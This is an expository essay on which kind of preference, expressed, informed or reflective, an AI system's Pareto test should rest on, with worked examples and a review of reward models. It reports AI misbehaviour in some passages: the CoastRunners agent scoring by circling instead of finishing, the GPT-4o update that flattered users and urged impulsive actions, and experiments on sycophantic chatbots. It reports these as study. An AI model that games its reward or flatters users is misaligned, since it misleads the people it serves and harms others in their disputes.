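# Expressed, informed and reflective preferences as the basis of Pareto improvement by AI systems

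## The Pareto test and three ways to read "better off"

A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The idea is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and economists use it to judge markets, taxes and public works. Miller (1998), in *Pareto principle*, illustrates it with a group that has shared out a basket of fruit. If the members can swap fruit so that some of them enjoy their share more and nobody enjoys it less, then under the Pareto principle they should keep swapping until no such exchange remains. Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people want or what is good for them, would apply the same test to an AI system's actions. The researcher known as Davidad, for instance, has proposed a Pareto constraint on powerful AI. Such a constraint has no content without a definition of "better off".

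The formal definition compares a proposed change x with a baseline situation b. Let W_i stand for how well off person i is. Then x is a Pareto improvement on b if W_i(x) ≥ W_i(b) for every person i, and W_i(x) > W_i(b) for at least one. This is the weak form, which is what people usually mean by "Pareto improvement". The strict form requires W_i(x) > W_i(b) for everyone. A situation is Pareto optimal, or Pareto efficient, when no feasible alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. This is a low standard. Even a society in which one person owns everything can be Pareto optimal, because any sharing would make that person worse off.

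The choice of baseline alone can decide whether a change passes the Pareto test. Suppose an AI system reorganises a hospital and a nurse's pay rises by 2%, when it would have risen by 5% without the system. If the baseline is the status quo, she is better off and the reorganisation may pass. If the baseline is a world without the AI system, she is worse off and it must fail. The test also protects whatever holdings people have in the chosen baseline, including those they acquired unfairly.

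### Why the test attracts alignment theorists

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two alignment problems. In direct alignment, an AI system pursues its operator's goals. In social alignment, it also takes account of everyone else it affects, which requires judging how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Economists usually do this with a social welfare function, which combines the utilities of all members of society into a single score. A utilitarian function adds them up, while a Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the worst-off member.

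Both formulas need a common scale for different people's wellbeing. Some economists deny that such a scale exists, which the philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, finds surprising. Even with a common scale, the two formulas can disagree about the same policy. A Pareto improvement avoids both problems. It raises the utilitarian sum without lowering the worst-off position, and nobody has to decide whether a gain of five units for one person outweighs a loss of three for another, because nobody loses. This is a considerable advantage for a developer who must build a system for people with different moral views.

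The Pareto test often gives no guidance. Korinek and Balwit describe the agreed part of a society's preferences as a partial ordering: people may all rank A above B and A above C, but have no common view on B and C. They count an AI system as socially aligned if its choices respect the agreed part. They expect that part to shrink as the group grows, and suggest enlarging it by accepting near-universal rather than universal agreement. They would also allow a system that creates a great deal of value but eliminates some jobs. The strict Pareto test would rule this out unless someone compensated the workers for their losses. Because one loser among millions is enough to block a change, the result depends heavily on who counts as a loser.

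### Preference and personal good

Economists commonly state the Pareto principle in terms of preferences. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2016) examines a version which says that if all members of a society express the same preference between two options, that judgement is compelling for the society. In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) thinks the principle untrue and calls it "an ill-begotten hybrid". On his view, people's preferences can bear on what ought to come about, as they do in a vote, and what is good for each person can bear on what is good overall. The Pareto principle mixes the two by inferring what is good overall from what individuals prefer.

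Broome replaces the preference-based Pareto principle with what he calls the principle of personal good: if one alternative is at least as good as another for everybody, and better for somebody, then it is better. The two principles have the same form, but they can lead to different conclusions when a person prefers something that is worse for her.

Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, starts from a definition common in economics books, under which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A, given the choice. According to the preference-satisfaction theory of good, A is then better for her because she prefers it. Broome offers his own tooth-brushing as a counterexample. He brushes thoroughly twice a day, rather than giving his teeth a quick swish, because he believes that thorough brushing protects them. His dentist has begun to hint that it wears them out. If the dentist is right,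 the option Broome prefers is worse for him, and an AI system that measured his welfare by his choices would count the damaging option as a gain.

Personal good in this sense includes more than prudence. Broome counts anything worth having as good for a person, including fun. Her tastes help determine what is good for her, so if kayaking thrills her more than climbing, kayaking is better for her. Economists suspect paternalism in any talk of a person's good that does not reduce to her preferences. Broome replies that talking about a person's good is not paternalistic, since it leaves open whether her preferences determine it. That seems right for a philosopher writing a book, but if an AI system is permitted to act on its own estimate of what is good for people, its mistakes would affect them.

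Broome attributes the appeal of a preference-based test to the liberal idea that people should run their own lives and the democratic idea that public decisions should follow what the public wants. These are reasons to let preferences decide what happens, even when the preferences favour the worse option. A democrat who believes the majority has picked the worse policy can consistently think that it should still go through.

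The case for a Pareto rule on AI divides in the same way. If a developer wants the rule to keep people from harm, the test should use personal good. If the developer wants a system that does nothing to people that they would refuse, the test should use what they actually prefer, and a refusal based on a mistake counts as much as any other. Both aims are respectable, but a rule cannot serve both when people are wrong about what is good for them. Much of the argument about AI and Pareto improvements is about which aim should take priority in those cases.

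### Three standards, and where they fall among Gabriel's targets

No instrument measures personal good directly, so a system applying the Pareto test must work from some kind of preference. The three main candidates are expressed, informed and reflective preferences.

An expressed preference is one read directly from what a person says, chooses, clicks or rates. An informed preference is what she would prefer if she had true beliefs about the options but the same basic desires. A reflective preference is what she would prefer if she had also deliberated, resolved her inner conflicts and decided which of her desires to endorse. For example, a man who buys cigarettes believing that they are harmless expresses a preference for smoking. If he learned the risk, he might stop, or he might continue because he cares more about the pleasure than about the years he could lose. If he would continue,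 but would decide after thinking hard about the craving that he doesn't want it to govern him, his reflective preference differs from his informed one.

An AI system can observe only expressed preferences. It must extrapolate informed and reflective preferences by using what it knows about a person to estimate what she would want under conditions that do not hold. The best-known proposal of this kind is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI system would follow what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected further.

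*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), by a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, gives a longer list of six things one might align an AI system with.

| Gabriel's target | What the AI system does | Nearest standard of "better off" |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Expressed preference, taken literally |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Expressed preference, with interpretation |
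| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows she prefers | Expressed preference, from conduct alone |
| Informed preferences | What she would want it to do if rational and informed | Informed preference |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Personal good |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | None: a moral standard, wider than anyone's welfare |

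Gabriel moves down the list because he finds a defect at each stage. A system that follows instructions literally can produce a result like that of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Similarly, an AI agent meant to win a boat race in the game CoastRunners scored highly by going round in circles and never finished. A system that understands intentions avoids this problem, but intentions can be misinformed or irrational.

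A system that infers people's goals from their behaviour must make assumptions about how rational they are, because many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour. Behaviour also provides little evidence of what people want in rare situations, such as emergencies. A more serious problem for a test of welfare is that people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or heavy discounting of the future. They have preferences about how others live, some of them malicious. They also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation. Changes made at the expense of those who had learned to expect least would then pass a Pareto test on expressed preferences most easily.

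Informed preferences are preferences corrected for ignorance and, in Gabriel's version, for faulty reasoning about means. Identifying them takes more than observation, because somebody has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences the system observes. The filter doesn't change people's ends. Gabriel cites David Hume for the point that full information and efficient reasoning are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or others.

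Philosophers disagree about whether a person's informed preferences are only a guide to her good or constitute it. Broome thinks the second view is closer to the truth than the theory his toothbrush example refutes, but still open to many objections. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers several of them, including the objection that nobody can feasibly reconstruct what a person's informed preferences would be. If the defence succeeds, an AI system that correctly estimated those preferences would have identified what is good for her. The estimate could still be wrong, and a theory of welfare does not supply a method for checking it.

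Reflective preference has no row in the table. Gabriel comes closest to it when he discusses a view he associates with Kant and Derek Parfit, among others, that reason governs our ends as well as our means. On that view, a person who gives his life to counting blades of grass, at the cost of his health and friendships, is irrational even if he counts well. Gabriel sets the view aside as contested and indeterminate. The reflective standard is less demanding because it lets the person decide which of his desires to endorse, without requiring them to fit a theory of worthwhile ends. If the grass-counter thinks it through and still wants to count, counting is his reflective preference.

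A Pareto test could also use people's interests directly. Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about interests than about rationality, and lists health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships among their usual components. But the test must classify each person as better off, worse off or unchanged. If a change improves a woman's health and reduces her autonomy, the list does not settle whether she has gained. The components have to be weighted, and the natural place to look for the weights is her own preferences, so we would still have to choose among the three standards.

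Gabriel favours values, since stealing may be in a person's interest without being permissible. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to implement, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Preferences could then be calculated from values. This approach is similar to the reflective standard, except that it starts from the reasons for a person's choices, while the reflective standard starts from her desires.

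Gabriel drew up his list mainly for one person using one AI system. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) also consider the competing claims of users, developers and society, and propose fair deliberation as the source of principles to govern those claims. A Pareto test requires a separate estimate for every person affected, and an error about any one of them can turn a pass into a failure.

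### Drexler's model: when growth makes room for everyone

Whether any important changes can pass the Pareto test depends partly on how much there is to share. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the very large growth advanced AI might bring would allow outcomes in which nearly everyone gains. His model is simple enough to work through by hand.

Two actors share total resources of 1 equally, so each holds 0.5. Each actor's utility is the natural logarithm of its holdings, so every doubling adds the same utility. If the total stays at 1 and one actor takes 0.9, that actor gains ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, and the other, left with 0.1, loses 1.61. No division of the fixed total is a Pareto improvement on any other.

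Suppose the total grows by half. An equal split gives each actor a gain of ln 1.5 = 0.41. An actor who takes 90% gains 0.99, more than twice as much, and leaves the other with 15% of the original total, well below where she began. Both could gain, but each is strongly tempted to take a share that makes the other worse off.

With growth to 1,000, an equal split gives each actor 500, a gain of ln(500/0.5) = ln 1000 = 6.91. An actor who takes 90% instead gains 7.50, only 0.59 more. The actor left with 10% still has 200 times her original holdings, a gain of 5.30, so the 90/10 split is also a Pareto improvement on the starting point.

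The extra 0.59 is ln 1.8, and it is the same at every level of growth, while the gain from settling for half rises with growth. Drexler adds that a grab invites conflict. In the model, if a failed grab leaves an actor with her original 0.5 and resources grow by half, she should try for 90% unless she thinks the chance of failure is above about 59%. If resources grow a thousandfold, an 8% chance of failure is enough to deter her. Drexler thinks the logarithm, if anything, overstates the temptation, since most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about receiving $200 million a year instead of $100 million.

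All of this assumes that each actor cares only about her own holdings. Suppose instead that each actor's utility is the logarithm of her own holdings minus b times the logarithm of the other's. If b is 1, an equal split of 1,000 is worth exactly as much to her as an equal split of 1, so growth makes neither actor better off. If b is smaller, she may welcome an equal split of the larger total but still object to an unequal one. For example, an actor who goes from half of the original total to 10% of the thousandfold total becomes 200 times richer, but if b is above about 0.71 (5.30 divided by 7.50), she is worse off by her own preferences and would veto the change.

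Drexler acknowledges that concern for relative status can limit the alignment of goals, but thinks a vast increase in absolute wealth would soften it somewhat. He calls the value people place on power over others "problematic" and connects it with security among unequal actors, where he believes stable defence is possible but calls for more work on it. He also says that the argument works only if the actors face one large decision. If the same growth reached them as a series of 50% steps, each step would bring back the temptation of the smaller case.

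Drexler describes futures that a wide range of today's actors would strongly prefer, and in which almost everyone is better off than now. Broome would distinguish these two claims. The model concerns incentives, so it supports only the first. As Drexler says, even that claim holds only if people understand the prospects in advance, so it is about informed preferences. Actors who did not believe in the growth would keep fighting over shares of the current total, which is 1 in the model.

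### Four people and two proposed changes

A smaller case shows what an AI system would have to know before it could apply the test. Two possible changes, X and Y, would affect four people: Ana, Ben, Carl and Dana. The system may make a change only if it is a Pareto improvement on leaving things as they are, so everyone's baseline is zero.

| Person | Change X | Change Y | What else bears on the case |
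|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pays 2 for something worth 10 if it works | Gets 2, but loses 10 if it proves harmful | X: she puts the chance that it works at 0.9; the evidence says 0.1. Y: she puts the chance of harm at 0.5; the evidence says 0.05 |
| Ben | +3 now, −5 later | −2 now, +3 later | He counts later effects at half |
| Carl | +1 | +2 | He loses half a unit for each unit that Dana gains |
| Dana | +1 | +6 | Nothing |

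Each person's figures are in that person's own units. The test does not compare Ana's units with Ben's, so nobody needs to know whether they are equal. This is also true of Carl's half unit, which is a rate of exchange within his own preferences. He resembles the actor in Drexler's model who cares what the other party has, and it is debatable whether his half unit is a loss of personal good or only of preference satisfaction.

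An uncertain effect counts as its size multiplied by its probability. This keeps the arithmetic short, but it treats one unit for certain as exactly as good as an even chance of two units or none. Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis and does not find it intuitively attractive. The choice of probability needs more justification. Ana cannot have a true belief about whether the thing will work before anyone has tried it, so her informed preference has to be based on the evidence instead. Broome points out that any judgement of what is good for people under uncertainty relies on somebody's probabilities. If the AI system decides what the evidence shows, the probabilities are the system's.

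## Starting from what people say, choose and rate

Expressed preferences come from several sources, which often conflict. People state what they want in surveys, votes and instructions. They also partly reveal it through what they buy, click on and spend time with, which is the evidence social media companies use to rank posts. Users of AI systems also rate answers, either by giving one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two. A woman might say in a survey that she wants blunt advice, then give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer. To judge whether flattery leaves her better or worse off, an AI system would first have to decide which of these counts as her preference.

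Statements, purchases and ratings each have weaknesses as evidence of what people want. A statement can cover any situation, including one that has never arisen, but the speaker gives up nothing by making it and may adjust it to suit whoever is listening. A purchase is better evidence that the buyer wants the thing, but it covers only what was on sale. Companies can collect millions of ratings cheaply, but these usually record the user's first impression of an answer, before acting on it.

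### How ratings become a reward

Developers train on ratings because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure. A developer first trains a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers now add other material, such as synthetic examples based on a written specification of how the model should behave, but human feedback is still central.

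The standard way to turn choices between pairs of answers into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Suppose 100 raters compare a flattering answer A with a candid answer B, and 80 of them choose A. The best fit gives A a probability of 0.8, so exp(r_A − r_B) = 0.8/0.2 = 4. A's reward is therefore higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and a language model trained on this reward will lean towards flattery.

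This kind of reward is a poor substitute for W_i in the Pareto test, because W_i is specific to one person and the reward pools everyone's ratings. The gap of 1.39 is the same whether every rater has an 80% chance of choosing A, or 80 raters always choose A and 20 always choose B. In the second case, replacing B with A makes 20 people worse off by their own account, so the change should fail the test even though it raises the pooled reward. A developer could fit a separate reward for each person, but would need far more ratings from each of them.

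The formula also determines only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no score means "as well off as before", and the baseline has to be one of the options people compare. The size of a gap reflects how consistently people choose one answer over another, which may have little to do with how much they care. If 99 raters out of 100 slightly prefer one typeface to another, the gap is ln 99 = 4.60, over three times the gap in the flattery example. This last defect doesn't matter for the Pareto test, which depends only on whether each person gains or loses.

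### The case for going no further

A developer could avoid most of these technical problems by asking each person affected whether she prefers the proposed change to the baseline. There are good reasons to accept her answer as it stands.

One reason to start from what people say, choose and rate is that they can check the result. If an AI system reports that Ana wants a change, she can say that it has misread her, and anyone can compare the report with what she said. If the system reports that she *would* want the change if she knew more, her objection no longer counts against the report, because the system can attribute it to her ignorance. This should worry anyone subject to such a system, because a company that wants its plans approved has a motive to find that objectors would agree if they were better informed.

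John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that even quite ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A nurse who turns down a better-paid night shift may have a father at home who cannot be left alone. An AI system that has only her employment record would treat the refusal as a mistake. Mill's argument is somewhat weaker for a system that has read someone's messages for ten years, but one could still hold that the decision is that person's to make.

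The economist Robert Sugden defends that position in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) without assuming that people are good judges of anything. Behavioural economists often treat some of a person's choices as errors, work out what she would prefer without them, and recommend policies that serve this corrected preference. Sugden opposes this practice. According to Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Sugden thinks that economists who do this picture people as rational beings wrapped in a layer of irrationality. Sugden replies that psychologists have given us no reason to believe that this inner rational being exists.

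A review published by the London School of Economics gives the example of a shopper who cares more about her health after seeing alarming statistics and more about chocolate when she is in the supermarket. Behavioural economists typically call her preference for health the genuine one. Sugden denies that either is more genuine, because people do not have consistent preferences that hold in every context. In his book, he imagines a cafeteria customer, SuperReasoner, who reasons perfectly but has ordinary human feelings. SuperReasoner may still want cake more when it is at the front of the counter, because wanting it more in one setting than in another is not a mistake in logic.

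If Sugden is right, a system that looks for a person's corrected preference may find several, one for each setting, and would then have to choose among them itself. His argument seems strongest against attempts to correct for framing and weakness of will. It has less force against correcting errors of fact, because someone who believes that cigarettes are harmless is wrong in every setting.

Sugden would judge policies by opportunity. He thinks having more options is in a person's interest, whether or not her choices form a coherent pattern. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he holds that opportunity takes priority over welfare, and over parts of welfare such as health, given the book's contractarian approach. A contractarian addresses recommendations to people deciding what they could all agree to, rather than to a ruler who decides what is good for them. Someone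 negotiating for herself has little reason to accept another party's theory of what she would really want. The approach makes each person the final authority on her own interests. In *"The Community of Advantage" by Robert Sugden*, Godden expects many readers to object to the moral relativism in this.

Others find Sugden's view of psychology too simple. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) objects that his standard assumes people reject any kind of self-constraint when they are unsure what they will want in future. Many people do constrain themselves, for example by installing software that locks them out of their phones at midnight. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it draws too little on psychology, including in its idea of agency.

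Even if we set these objections aside, Sugden's view supports AI systems that make offers people can decline, not systems that act on predicted preferences alone. If a system infers from Ana's clicks that she wants something and then goes ahead, it satisfies a predicted preference without giving her a choice. A Pareto test in the spirit of his view would pass a change if it gave someone new options and took none away from anyone. This test works well for a new product, but less well for a hospital reorganisation, which nurses can't accept or decline individually.

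### What users rewarded in GPT-4o

Whether people know their own lives is partly an empirical question, and the ratings that AI companies collect provide some evidence about it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

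OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer, more careful account, OpenAI says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. We therefore cannot tell from this episode how much of the damage came from the ratings.

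Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. A Pareto test based on the same users' expressed preferences would presumably have approved the update too.

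User feedback was also among the signals that OpenAI monitored in the two days after launch, before it withdrew the update. This gives some support to defenders of expressed preferences, since one could conclude that the company needed to listen to its users for longer. OpenAI did promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But it also committed to blocking future launches over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good, which is a step away from treating users' verdicts as final.

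### Experiments on sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. The researchers first compared 11 language models with humans and found that, on average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

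The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute based on such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

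| Measure, sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic advice | Imagined disputes | Real disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. After the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic model were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Some called such models "objective" or "fair". Telling readers that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

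Most of these outcomes are intentions people stated immediately afterwards. The closest measure of behaviour was an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. An apology or admission of fault appeared in 75% of the letters written after non-sycophantic advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval, so some of the measured effect may come from criticism making people more contrite as well as from flattery making them less so.

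It is harder to say whether the flattered users were worse off. A person who declines to apologise for something she was right to do has lost nothing. The forum's verdict gives some reason to think that an apology was due in the imagined disputes, but nobody established who was at fault in the real ones. The clearest potential harm is to the other party to the quarrel, who is less likely to receive an apology and never rates the conversation. A Pareto test based only on users' ratings leaves that person out, however wisely users rate the answers.

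Two follow-up studies share authors with the original, so neither is an independent replication. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants and adds the neutral condition that the original lacked. In one study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to cite its objective advice.

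In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those with the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. This measure was exploratory. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. The original results may therefore depend partly on the comparison with outright criticism.

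The second follow-up, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gave 2,610 people the same sycophantic chatbot under different banners. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered participants' trust in it. The warning had no reliable effect on how right they thought they had been or on their willingness to repair the conflict, though the data are consistent with a small benefit. Evidently, people can trust an adviser less and still keep the opinion it gave them.

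People do not always like flattery from AI systems. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants mostly found replies less warm once the flattery became heavy, but in personal relationship conflicts perceived warmth rose again for the most extreme replies. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also cites earlier research in which the effect of agreement on trust depended on the task and on how the system expressed its agreement. Ratings may be a better guide for some uses of AI than for others, and personal advice looks like one of the worse cases.

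### What users of Claude rated highly

Laboratory participants may not resemble people who seek advice for their own reasons. Sharma and McCain, of the AI company Anthropic, and two outside co-authors studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead to actions that do not fit the user's values. A version of Claude classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings in a validation set fell within one severity level of a human's.

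Anthropic's summary puts severe potential for distorted beliefs at about 1 conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements at 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions at 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The researchers found signs of actual harm involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, since a user who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

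Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, but less often than average when the text suggested that the conversation had actually led to a distorted value judgement or action. For example, some users sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and later complained to Claude that "it wasn't me".

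Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see such exchanges in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. That reading is reasonable, but the researchers compared different conversations rather than asking the same people to rate the same conversation twice. They also used expressions of regret as one sign that harm had occurred, so the low ratings in that group result partly from how they selected the conversations.

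The result for beliefs is more troubling for the expressed standard, because users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still gave above-average ratings. If a company waited to collect ratings until users had seen the consequences, it might find out that the man regretted his message. But a rating from someone who still believed, with Claude's encouragement, that her colleagues were conspiring against her would not reveal that anything had gone wrong.

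The harm such ratings do depends on how developers use them. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the preference model favoured. Selecting for higher scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This suggests that training on a broader set of judgements removed the preference for disempowering answers that one would expect from raw thumbs-up data, but did not teach the preference model to mark them down.

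Sugden's supporters could fairly question the whole framework. Sharma and colleagues count a value judgement as distorted when it is not authentic to the user's own values, which presupposes a standard above what the user says and does. They acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer. A shy man who wants someone else to write his messages may be getting what he asked for. The objection is weaker for the users who expressed regret, because they were judging the outcome by their own standards.

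### When people hide what they want

All of this assumes that people at least try to report their preferences, but they often have reason not to. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why communist governments in eastern Europe seemed secure until shortly before they fell in 1989. Many citizens disliked their government, but few would say so until others did.

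Public opinion can differ greatly from private opinion. For example, ten employees might all dislike a proposed reorganisation, but two will object only if at least one other person already has, a third only after two people have, a fourth after three, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. Nobody goes first, so an AI system that collects their views records unanimous consent. If either of the first two becomes willing to speak alone, the other follows, then the third, and eventually all ten object, even though nobody's opinion of the reorganisation has changed.

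Under the Pareto test, one honest objection is enough to block a change, so anyone who might object can come under pressure. If nine people stand to gain and one can stop them, the nine have a strong reason to push her to agree. A secret ballot would help, but a system that must check each person's position, and perhaps compensate those who lose, has to know who they are. Employees may also reasonably suspect that their managers can see what they told the system.

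Someone who says yes out of fear knows what she wants, so the remedy is to make it safe for her to say what that is, without having to correct her beliefs or values. If the system instead overrules her yes because she may have been pressured, it is again acting on its own estimate of her preferences, and she can no longer protect herself by contradicting it.

### The expressed verdicts on X and Y

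If Ana, Ben, Carl and Dana answer honestly, their expressed preferences follow from their beliefs, Ben's habit of giving later effects half weight, and Carl's dislike of Dana's gains.

| Person | Change X | Change Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = +7 | 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 |
| Ben | 3 − 0.5 × 5 = +0.5 | −2 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 |
| Carl | 1 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 | 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 |
| Dana | +1 | +6 |
| Pareto test | Passes | Fails |

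X passes even the strict form of the Pareto test, because all four people expect to gain. Y fails because Ana, Ben and Carl would each veto it. Dana would much rather have Y than X, but her larger gain cannot offset anyone else's loss. X would also rate higher than Y. In a direct comparison, three of the four would choose X, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices would give it a reward ln 3 = 1.10 higher than Y's.

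A system that considers only expressed preferences would therefore carry out X with everyone's consent. Ana would consent too, even though the evidence indicates that what she is paying for has only a 10% chance of working.

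## Correcting for false beliefs

Ana agreed to X because she was mistaken about one fact. An AI system that relied on her informed preference would correct the mistake.

People often correct for one another's false beliefs. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an explanation of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that instead, because you expect your friend would want it if they knew what was there. In another version, there is orange juice, but your friend doesn't know it is poisonous. Bringing it would follow the request exactly but wouldn't help your friend.

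### The procedure

The system first has to separate what a person wants from what she believes. It then keeps her basic desires fixed, replaces her beliefs with the best-supported ones, and works out what she would prefer. Yudkowsky describes this procedure in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88. Suppose someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model of her decisions predicts that she will drink it. If the AI can divide the model into values and beliefs, replace her belief about the glass with its own knowledge, and run the model again, the model will predict that she chooses water.

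In symbols, let u_i(o) be the value that person i places on outcome o, and let q(o|x) be the best-supported probability of that outcome if change x goes ahead. The informed value of x to her is

V_i(x) = Σ q(o|x) × u_i(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Her expressed value follows from the same formula with her own probabilities in place of q. Since u_i is the same in both calculations, any difference between the results comes from her beliefs.

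For Ana, X is now worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and Y is worth 2 − 0.05 × 10 = +1.5.

| Person | X, expressed | X, informed | Y, expressed | Y, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +7 | −1 | −3 | +1.5 |
| Ben | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Carl | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Dana | +1 | +1 | +6 | +6 |
| Pareto test | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

X now fails because Ana would lose by it. Ana no longer objects to Y, but it still fails because Ben and Carl do. Ben knows what Y would bring him and when, so giving the later effects half weight is not a factual mistake. Carl knows exactly how much Dana would gain, and dislikes it.

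The system can reach these verdicts without a precise probability. Ana breaks even on X if the chance of success is 20%, and on Y if the chance of harm is 20%. A reviewer who doubts the 10% figure for X therefore only has to judge whether the true figure could be above 20%, which is usually easier than estimating it precisely.

The two corrections to Ana's beliefs carry different risks. Correcting her view of X protects her from something she had agreed to, and if the system is wrong, she misses a gain but is no worse off than under the baseline. Correcting her view of Y removes her objection, so if the system is wrong and Ben and Carl don't object, it would harm Ana even though she had said no. The system can reduce this risk by showing Ana the evidence and asking again. Extrapolation is harder to avoid when a change affects millions of people or when there is no time to ask.

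### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

Philosophers developed the idea of informed preference to explain what makes something good for a person. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) give the case of Ahmed, who wants to catch the 7pm train and believes he must leave the house at 6pm. He would rather stay at home longer, and leaving at 6.30 would be early enough, so his preference for leaving at 6 is defective by his own standards. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) points out that ignorance can also hide benefits, since a person who has never tasted pineapple may not want it even if they would love it. A Pareto test on expressed preferences would not count the pineapple as a gain.

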